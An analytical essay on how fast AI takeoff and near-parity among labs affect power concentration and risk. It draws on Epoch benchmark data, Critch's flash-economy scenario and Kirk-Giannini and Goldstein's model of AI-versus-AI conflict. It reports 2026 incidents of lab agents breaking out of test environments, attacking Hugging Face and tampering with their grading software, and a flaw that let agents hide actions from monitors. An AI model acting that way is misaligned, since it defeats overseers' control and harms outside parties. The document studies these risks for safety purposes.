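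The gap also depends on how rivals copy the leader. Stealing a finished model could remove most of a lead at once, however large the lead was, so it matters most how often thefts succeed. Suppose spies copy the leader's best model at random times, about once every two years on average, regardless of how fast research is going. They would succeed about three times on average in a six-year takeoff, but would have only about a 31 percent chance of succeeding even once in a nine-month takeoff.

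Buying access could be quicker than theft. In an online post, Parker Whitfill imagines a company that uses each of its models to train the next and then releases the latest. A fast follower could use that model to train a better one and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use, though it would give up some revenue.

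At a steady rate, diffusion closes less of the gap between leader and follower in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models the gap between a leading and a following economy. He gives the example of a technology gap that would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. He measures the gap in logarithms, so halving it turns a ratio of 8 into one of about 2.8. Diffusion at that rate would reduce a ratio of 8 to about 1.7 over a ten-year takeoff, but only to about 6 over a one-year takeoff.

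A leader can pull away even while its technology keeps leaking to its rival, because other forces can outweigh diffusion. In Sytsma's model, better AI makes it easier for an economy to use AI widely, and wide use generates experience that makes the AI better. Suppose that without this feedback, the gaps between leader and rival in AI quality and use would each shrink at 14 percent a year. In the simplest version of the model, with plentiful hardware and fast investment, both gaps still grow if the product of the two feedback effects is greater than 0.14 × 0.14. Two effects of 0.15 a year would be just enough. Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, which produced both convergence and runaway leads.

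### How large a gap amounts to dominance?

A ratio of 8 counts as "far ahead" in the tables above, but it may not be enough to control the world. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage includes no number, and people who try to supply one reach very different answers.

Clarke and Martin describe an economic intuition that a project can overpower the rest of the world only if it has a large share of something decisive, such as world output or the computing power used for AI. Sytsma cites Tom Davidson's argument that economic scale alone could give this kind of dominance. By this standard, the leader's ratio to its nearest rival can be misleading, because its share also depends on the number of rivals. If capabilities add up, a leader with eight times the capability of each of ten rivals has less than the rivals combined. With only three such rivals, it has 73 percent of the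 total.

A reader of Kokotajlo's review proposed economic power as an upper limit on the advantage needed for domination. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone, without new methods of persuasion or hidden weaknesses in its opponents. A smaller advantage might be enough if such methods worked. Sytsma classes a simulated lead as severe when the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's, but he chose that threshold to sort his results, not to estimate what domination requires.

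The historical view is that people have often gained enormous power from a very small base. Clarke and Martin's example is Hitler, who in 1920 had a tiny share of the world's resources and within about 20 years controlled a major state and had started a war that killed tens of millions. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about companies. He imagines a corporation, probably one already controlled by its own AI systems, gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, rather than by defeating the United States in a war.

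These cases show that a small group can take over a much larger institution, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Many other extremists wanted power in 1920 and never got it, and none of the successful ones took over the whole world. So we can't safely assume that a lab with a tiny share of world output is harmless, but we also can't work out from these cases what share would make it dangerous.

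The kind of advantage matters as much as its size. Another reader of the review distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. For example, a lab could be only slightly ahead in general but far ahead in breaking into computer systems, which a single ratio would not show.

Even a high ratio may not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia could threaten nuclear escalation. As long as a state can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike, there is a limit to what even a much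 stronger rival can demand.

An attacker could remove that limit only by destroying the other side's weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the missiles. AI might help with all of these, for example by combining data from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real target, and the defender could respond cheaply with decoys or faster mobile launchers.

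Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A very fast takeoff could open dangerous periods before they adapt. Some advances would also be hard to notice. Other states could see a rival building a huge network of underwater sensors, but they might not know that it had found a much better way to analyse data it already collected. However, armed forces need time to test new systems and change their plans, which slows the leader too.

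This delay is a reason not to treat equal ratios as equal power. The ratio is 8 in both unipolar cells of the first table, but the rival reaches the leader's present level in three months in the fast takeoff and in six years in the slow one. If the leader took a year to turn a new capability into working weapons, a rival three months behind would have the same capability long before the weapons were ready. The leader would have better AI by then, but it would face the same delay in putting that AI to use. A leader with a six-year margin would have time to build the weapons and use them.

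Deterrence might fail in other ways. It does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf. It also relies on the attacker fearing retaliation. An AI acting on its own might care little about losing cities, though it would have reason to protect the power stations and chip factories it needed. A company or an AI that gained control of a nuclear-armed government from within, as Kokotajlo imagines, would not have to overcome that government's missiles.

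## How could AI advance very fast and still be shared by several labs?

If AI capability doubles every month, a lab six months behind the leader has 1/64 of its capability. Several labs can share a takeoff that fast only if the others match each of the leader's advances within weeks. They might keep up because they use similar methods and amounts of computing power, or because they copy one another quickly. It would also help if no lab could make much progress without new chips, since many companies help make them.

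### A breakthrough that everyone receives

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a fast takeoff with many participants, which he calls a "flash economy". He takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen.

On Day 1, an imaginary company called CoinMart launches a digital currency. To encourage people to use it, CoinMart releases open-source software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that do business on their own behalf. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a share of the profits. Five DAOs are operating by Day 30, and dozens by Day 60.

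A DAO could earn more money with better negotiating software, so most DAOs soon buy computing power to experiment with new methods. By Day 90 many can predict the behaviour of companies and stock markets very reliably, and many run their own AI research programmes. By Day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and within the first six months they start building mines and well-defended factories. In the second half of the year, one rich DAO builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day and eventually 100,000. Most people are delighted, and governments are slow to object.

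In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but they avoid conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Humans eventually die out as the resources they need run low.

The story depends on CoinMart's decision on Day 1 to give its software away, which it does because it profits when more people use the currency. If it had kept the software secret and run every DAO itself, the same breakthrough could have produced one dominant company. An early leak would have had much the same effect as the release.

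The release explains why the DAOs start out equal, but not why they would stay equal once they do their own research. Some fall behind, and only three take part in the final expansion. Each factory at that stage produces five more a day, so the number of factories grows sixfold daily while materials last. A DAO that started one day late would have a sixth as many factories as its rival. The three giants survive side by side more because they agree to divide the Earth than because they are equally capable.

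Critch also suggests that competition among several groups could cause rapid growth. He thinks factories that build factories may be more likely in a multipolar world, because competition favours whoever produces things faster. Bostrom expected a faster takeoff to leave fewer contenders. Both effects could occur in the same takeoff, and Critch's story gives no way to tell which would be stronger.

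The actors in the story are AI systems, and no lab plays an important part after Day 1. If a handful of labs advanced at nearly the same rate, they could stay near parity without giving anything away to the public.

### Labs that cross the threshold together

Labs that train similar models with similar amounts of computing power should be able to automate AI research at about the same time. Their growth rates after that should also be close, which matters more over a year than automating at the same time. Suppose two labs start equally capable, and one doubles its capability every month while the other takes 10 percent longer. After twelve months, the faster lab is about 2.1 times as capable. If the slower lab took two months to double, the faster lab would be 64 times as capable.

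The time it takes to train a model also limits how far a lab can get before its rival crosses the threshold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this time at about three months for a new leading model. But long training runs also make progress uneven. Suppose two labs each release a model every three months, with each lab's releases falling halfway between the other's. If frontier capability doubles every month, each new model is 8 times as capable as the lab's previous one and about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's latest. The labs are level on average, but one is always well ahead. More frequent updates would narrow these temporary leads, and Forethought notes that improving an already trained model takes much less time than training a new one.

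In September 2026, within eleven days of each other, two leading labs reported progress in automating their own research. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Anthropic, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

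Those announcements don't establish that the two labs were equally advanced. The labs assessed themselves using different measures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. There is a little outside evidence, but only for OpenAI. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied contributions to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. This fits OpenAI's account, but it concerns only one project.

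### Copying within weeks

Labs that cross the threshold later could still catch up by copying the leader, but copying helps less the longer it is delayed. A researcher who moves to a rival lab knows what worked and what failed, but her old lab will complete another three doublings if she has to wait three months before starting. A published method becomes available to every lab at once, but the lab that developed it can use it privately for months before publishing.

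As soon as the leader sells access to its model, other labs can distill it by training their own models on its answers. Distillation usually transfers skills without revealing how the leader produced them, so a follower may need to repeat it with every new model. Stealing the weights would give a rival the complete model, but spies might not succeed before a short takeoff was over. If the leader publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model the same day.

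Copying becomes more powerful when the models can do AI research. A lab that copies such a model can immediately use it to work on the next improvement, whereas a spy who steals a bomb design doesn't get the team that designed it.

A copied model still needs chips to run on. According to Forethought, the actor with the most AI chips and the best initial algorithms could go through a software intelligence explosion faster than its rivals. Open weights would remove the difference in algorithms, but a small company could not run nearly as many automated researchers as a large lab. Copying is therefore more likely to keep several rich labs level with each other than to help everyone else catch up.

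### When progress needs other companies' factories

In Hanson's economy of brain emulations, no firm could dominate easily because each depended on many others. Forethought applies a similar idea to the AI supply chain. It describes three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in how much of the work of improving AI must be automated before progress accelerates.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who holds power |
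|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software alone | Training new models: months | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, possibly a single company |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Producing the new chips: many months | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Building chip factories: years | About 90% | Many companies, including miners, builders and energy producers |

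Forethought calls these probabilities very rough, and they leave out possible obstacles such as regulation and war. It expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are. An AI-technology explosion would also need countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, because they can expand industry quickly.

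Dependence on suppliers could keep labs at similar capability levels if they all had to wait for the same new chips and got them at about the same time. But the explosions that spread power most widely also have the longest delays. A takeoff that had to wait for new chip factories would probably last more than a year. In Forethought's gradual scenario, a full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, though capability eventually doubles in months or less.

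In its rapid scenario, a large software explosion comes first and shortens the delays in making chips and factories. Industry then expands quickly, but one lab may have pulled far ahead before it needs anyone else's help. If capability doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold. Forethought thinks better software alone might eventually raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) about a trillionfold, though this is very uncertain. If capability is measured by effective compute, a lab might therefore complete a one-year takeoff on the chips it already had.

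In another of Forethought's scenarios, the software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, or ten monthly doublings. This is more favourable to parity because, if all the labs reached the same limit, those a few weeks behind would catch up while the leader waited for better hardware.

Even then, labs that share power with suppliers may not be near parity with each other. One lab could lead all others while relying on a chipmaker that could cut it off. A chipmaker could also create a leader by selling its best chips to only one lab.

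### How close the leading labs have been

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, when Epoch published its analysis. The median model led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

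Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The next table converts delays into index points at that rate. Its last column shows the ratio that the same delay would produce if capability doubled every month.

| Measured delay | Length | Index points at 15 a year | Ratio with monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time a model stayed on top | 7 weeks | 2 | 3.1 |
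| Average lag of open-weight models | 4 months | 5 | 16 |
| Average lag of Chinese models | 7 months | 9 | 128 |

Epoch AI gives a slightly lower rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, which barely changes the conversions.

The seven-week figure is an imperfect measure of one lab's lead over the others, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same lab. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 Pro exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Between labs, Epoch's table shows that Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 about three and a half months after GPT-5's release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro only 23 days later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days.

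Differences this small are hard to measure. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, and the range for Fable 5 is almost identical. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by one point, although Epoch's table puts it slightly behind. Epoch recalculates the index whenever it adds results, so old scores can change. It also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks.

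Epoch AI compared the scores of open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026 and found that open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is larger than the 5 points in the table because Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. An open model passes if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must instead have a higher central estimate, the lag rises to six months, which converts to 7.5 points.

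There is some evidence that leads can shrink when progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. The pace then nearly doubled, while the longest lead fell from about a year to about three months. But the year-long lead was GPT-4's, an outlier, which makes it a weak baseline. The lag of open-weight models did not shrink in the same way. Epoch estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its estimate for 2026.

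Labs can also be nearly level when countries are not. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average.

None of these scores measures capability as a ratio, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80. A gap of 8 points might matter little for writing emails but a great deal for automating research. The scores also leave out models that labs have not released. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's o3 was published in December 2024, and the version Epoch tested was released almost four months later, in April 2025. A delay that long could hide a lead much longer than seven weeks, or it could hide parity if a rival had an equally good model that it had not released.

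A more recent score suggests a larger gap. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. In September, Epoch's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed that model at 167. At the recent rate, a seven-point gain takes more than five months. But the two scores may come from different calculations of the index, and Globaia leaves open whether the jump is a one-off.

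### Three labs over twelve months

To see what parity would require in a fast takeoff, suppose that labs A, B and C all double their capability every month for a year. B is one week behind A, and C is three weeks behind. If A starts with a capability of 100, they progress as follows:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 85 | 62 |
| Month 6 | 6,400 | 5,450 | 3,960 |
| Month 12 | 409,600 | 349,000 | 253,500 |

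Each lab becomes about 4,000 times as capable, but A stays about 1.2 times as capable as B and 1.6 times as capable as C. A and B are near parity. C is a borderline case, since A may be able to do a few important things that C cannot, but any such advantage lasts only three weeks. A seven-week margin, like the recent ones, would make A about three times as capable as its rival. If progress accelerated until capability was doubling every week, even C's three-week lag would make A eight times as capable as C.

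Parity could end if one lab became more secretive. Suppose A stops publishing research and selling access to its best models in month 6. Without A's ideas and outputs, B and C need 25 percent longer for each doubling. By month 12, A is 2.7 times as capable as B and 3.7 times as capable as C. B is as capable as A was about six weeks earlier, but at its slower pace it would need almost eight weeks to reach A's present level. A would lose revenue, though, and it would also slow down if it had been learning from its rivals.

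A temporary shortage of chips could have a lasting effect. If C progressed at half speed for three months, it would complete one and a half doublings while A completed three. A would then be 4.6 times as capable as C and more than nine weeks ahead. C could keep pace again once its chip supply was restored, but it would need to copy A or grow faster than A to close the gap.

The effect of a merger depends on what capability means. If it means the amount of research a lab can do, A and B could merge at the start and reach 185, three times C's level. If it means the hardest task a lab's systems can complete, merging two similar labs would add little at first, although the new lab could use its combined chips to run bigger experiments.

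A government could end parity by taking over all three labs and merging them. Only labs abroad would then compete with the merged lab, and one that was seven months behind would have 1/128 of its capability, even before counting any gain from the merger. A government could also change the balance between the labs without intending to. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government directive. If a similar order stopped all of A's research for one month, A would fall from first place to last, and B would be 1.7 times as capable as A and C 1.2 times.

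## Which dangers does a fast takeoff among near equals favour?

By the end of the year imagined above, labs A, B and C have each become about 4,000 times as capable, and none can easily overpower the others. Such fast progress gives everyone else little time to respond. Because the labs are nearly equal, all three have to make their systems safe, and any lab that stops to do so falls behind.

### Misalignment: little time and shared faults

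Suppose a lab's engineers need two months to notice that a model is misleading its overseers, find the cause and retrain the model. If capability doubles every two years, the lab's newest model is about 6 percent more capable by the time they finish. If it doubles every month, the newest model is four times as capable, and a repair that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

Work done years earlier can't fully make up for this. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so looking for such problems in them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach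 critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the latest models are always the most informative, a fast takeoff leaves researchers only weeks or months between the first models worth studying and the first really dangerous ones.

How much extra time helps also depends on what alignment requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment instead requires a discovery that nobody knows how to look for, a few more months might achieve little, and the speed of takeoff would matter less.

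Several nearly equal labs have more chances than a single leader to build a dangerously misaligned system. Suppose each of three labs has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. But the labs hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar models in similar ways, so a fault in their shared methods could appear in all three. The middle row of the table assumes a 50 percent chance that a single shared cause determines all three results.

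| How the labs' faults are related | At least one lab fails | All three labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 0.1% |
| Even chance of a shared cause | 19% | 5% |
| Always a shared cause | 10% | 10% |

Similar training makes it less likely that at least one lab will fail but much more likely that all of them will fail together. Which effect matters more depends on whether aligned systems could contain a misaligned one. If one misaligned system alone could cause a catastrophe, three independent labs are nearly three times as dangerous as a single lab. If only a failure at all three would be catastrophic, three independent labs are a hundred times safer than one, but shared faults remove that protection. Hurried testing would increase the risk in every case. If it raised each lab's chance of failure from 10 to 20 percent, three independent labs would have a 49 percent chance of at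 least one failure.

### The test incidents of 2026

There is some small-scale evidence on faults shared across labs. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents as a devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the software that graded its work. The damage was small, but he says similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

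The incidents plausibly have a common cause. All four companies train models to complete difficult tasks and then test them in environments that are supposed to be isolated, so models that learn to succeed by any available means can cause the same kind of trouble at each company.

But four incidents at four companies don't establish that the failures were correlated. If each company independently had a 90 percent chance of at least one such incident in a year, there would be a 66 percent chance that all four had one. If each had only a 20 percent chance, the chance of all four having one would be 0.16 percent, and a shared cause would be a much better explanation. Nobody knows the true rates. The companies also looked harder for such incidents after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has broadly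 reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

"Entering an outside system" also covers different failures: a model could deliberately get around a barrier or use a connection that a careless engineer left open. A better test of correlation would give every lab's models the same tasks and check whether they misbehave on the same ones more often than expected by chance, given each model's failure rate.

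### Misuse: the weakest safeguards decide

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one lab's model to provide it. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a system can give such help depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. If only one company has a good enough model, an attacker can get help only if that company's safeguards fail. If five companies sell equally good models and each independently has a 95 percent chance of having sound safeguards, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one does not. An attacker who can try all five will probably find any model with unsound safeguards. Having five labs also gives thieves five sets of model weights to try to steal instead of one.

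The speed of the takeoff determines how many new dangers defenders face at once. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes one new kind of attack possible, that defenders need six months to prepare for it, and that criminals can get the necessary model after four months. Criminals can then use each new attack for two months before the defences are ready. If capability doubles every two years, people are exposed for two months out of every 24. If it doubles every month, defenders are always working on six problems, and criminals can always exploit two of them.

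A recent software flaw shows how slow defence can be. In September 2026, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Users had to wait more than half a year for the repair, and each then had to install it.

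More effort spent finding software flaws can eventually favour the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* explains why, using an argument from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that they find the same one is 1 percent. If the defender finds and repairs 99, the chance that the attacker's flaw still works is 1 percent. AI could help defenders reach that point, and several labs could search for flaws at the same time. In a fast takeoff, however, defenders would have to reach it before the next models found new kinds of flaw, and hospitals and power companies would still install repairs at a human pace.

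### Accidents: rushed releases and systems that interact

A lab with a one-week lead loses it by testing a model for three weeks if its rivals release theirs immediately. The lab therefore has a reason to test less, connect the model to customers' systems sooner and leave more of the checking to other AI systems. Hurried people also make more mistakes. OpenAI's incident in September 2026 began with a configuration error that one of its research models used to get limited access to the internet. The error was an accident, although the model's use of it may also have been misalignment.

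Outside reviewers can catch some errors. Earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October. If capability had doubled every month in the meantime, much more capable agents could have used any weakness the reviewers missed.

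Other accidents could happen even if every system worked as designed. Suppose factories use AI from three labs to decide when to run their machines. All three systems predict that electricity will be cheapest at two in the morning, move production to that hour and overload the grid. Each lab tested its own system and found nothing wrong. A single company running all the factories could have staggered their schedules, but here no one coordinates the three systems. Similar training makes the accident more likely because it leads the systems to choose the same hour.

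The number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test. Three systems form only three pairs, but if each lab's customers produce ten customised versions, there are 30 systems and 435 pairs. With monthly updates, every pair would need retesting each month. Most failures from such combinations would probably stay local, as a blackout does, and people could repair the damage. But errors in some systems, such as those that warn of a missile attack, can trigger something much larger.

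### Structural risk: the cost of waiting

Each lab might prefer that all three slow down, but each could still do better by continuing, whatever the others do. The faster progress is, the further a lab falls behind by waiting. A lab that stops for six weeks falls behind an equal rival by about 4 percent if capability doubles every two years, and by a factor of 2.6 if capability doubles every month. In formal models of such races, such as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams can take greater risks when they know more about one another's progress.

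Competition can also spread good practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company influences others more but also speeds up the whole field. Recruitment takes months or years to change a company, though, so this might have little effect in a takeoff that lasts only a year.

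Governments face a similar problem with higher stakes. If capability doubles every month, a country whose best lab is seven months behind is far weaker than its rival. Its leaders might sabotage or attack foreign computing centres while they still can. Parity between countries would reduce this fear but not remove it, because a three-month interruption to one country's progress would leave it behind by a factor of eight.

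The political scientist James Fearon described two reasons why rational opponents may fight even though a bargain would leave both better off. They may have private information about their strength and reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Both conditions could hold in a fast takeoff, because outsiders can see little of a lab's progress, and a state that gains a large advantage next month can break the promises it made this month.

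### Do close rivals prevent each other from pausing?

If labs lose this much by waiting, we might expect those near parity never to pause. Anthropic's policy gives this view some support. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

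Both leading companies nevertheless paused some training that summer. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of the training that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in favour of slower development. In September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October after strengthening its security.

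Anthropic then paused without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on 30 November the company announced a delay to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay runs from November until at least January. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work, and that it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

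These pauses show that labs in close competition can still stop for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence about what labs would do in a fast takeoff. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at the recent pace, six weeks of progress adds less than two points on Epoch AI's index. In a fast takeoff, few companies would give up a factor of 2.6 as readily.

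Anthropic may also have been further ahead than usual. If the seven-point gap between its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is real, Anthropic paused while several months ahead, which its February policy would allow.

Anthropic's other, smaller new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks.

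Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models, except through safety work. Over Häggström's six generations, such waits would add 12 to 18 months, which could turn a fast takeoff into one of intermediate length. A lab that adopted them alone might fall far behind, but if every lab did so, their relative positions would barely change. Amodei doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because one company that ignored the limits could endanger everyone. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

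Even labs that wanted to slow down together might have legal trouble, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei suggested that governments facilitate talks between labs and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Negotiating the exemptions after a one-year takeoff had begun would use up much of the time the exemptions were meant to save.

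### The case that several AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, by contrast, tentatively argue that people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one, because humanity would be less likely to lose all its power. They have in mind AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves.

If one AI defeats all the others, humanity's safety depends largely on whether that AI is aligned. If there are many AIs and 10 percent of them are aligned, humanity has some powerful advocates. People might also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a single dominant AI would have to be perfectly aligned at the first attempt. He thinks a balance among several AIs is more likely than dominance by one, partly because competitors are so closely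 matched.

To work out when more than one AI would survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that the first AI tries to disable the second before it has defended itself. Their model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
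- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second AI needs to plan and complete a defence.

The first AI can attack after TT + AT. The second is safe after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so only one AI survives if

AT < LT + DT

In one of their examples, the lag lasts months while attacks and defences take days, and the probability of a single survivor is at least 92 percent. In another, the lag averages 15 time units, an attack 30 and a defence 3. The defender is then usually ready long before the attack, so the probability of a single survivor is only about 0.3 percent.

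A rival that is only one week behind may still not survive. If it needs three days to complete its defence, any attack that takes less than ten days succeeds. Taken literally, the model also implies that near parity is safer for the second AI in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If progress is slow, two labs can be almost equally capable even when one is six months behind, but the leader then has those six months in which to attack. This result assumes that an attack always succeeds if it comes before the defence is complete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that relative capability might also matter, in which case the speed of takeoff would affect the outcome even for a fixed lag.

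An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. If the values of victory, failure and not attacking are W, F and N, and the chance of victory is p, attacking has the higher expected value when

p > (N − F)/(W − F)

Suppose that, to an AI, defeating a rival is worth 100, leaving the rival alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 50. The AI attacks if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to zero, the AI attacks only if that chance is above 60 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker.

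They also find that AIs have more reason to defend themselves when they don't know which of them is ahead. Near parity would create this uncertainty, since labs a week apart may be unable to tell who leads. Having more rivals also makes an attacker less likely to defeat them all. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each one, it has a 73 percent chance of defeating all of three rivals, but only a 35 percent chance of defeating all of ten.

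Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it, and that frequent wars could make a single AI less risky than several. They also warn against simply encouraging more developers, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable it.

### Deals among AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their model that the AIs do not bargain, and they defend this assumption with Fearon's two conditions. A weaker AI gains nothing by conceding if the stronger one can still attack afterwards. They add that successful bargaining would make it more likely that several AIs survive.

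But having several AIs survive may not protect people if the AIs make deals that leave people out. AIs might be able to make binding commitments that human governments can't, for example by inspecting one another's code or building a joint successor that serves an agreed mixture of their goals. They could still be counted as several AIs, but they would act like a single power. In Critch's flash economy scenario, three groups of systems avoid war by dividing up the Earth, and humans have no share in the agreement.

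Whether people were included in such a deal would depend on who represented them. If one of ten equally strong AIs were aligned, it might insist on a tenth of the benefits for humanity, which could be a lot. But the other nine could decide that they would lose less by defeating it than by giving up that share. If similar training had given all ten the same misaligned goal, none of them would represent humanity, and they would have little to disagree about.

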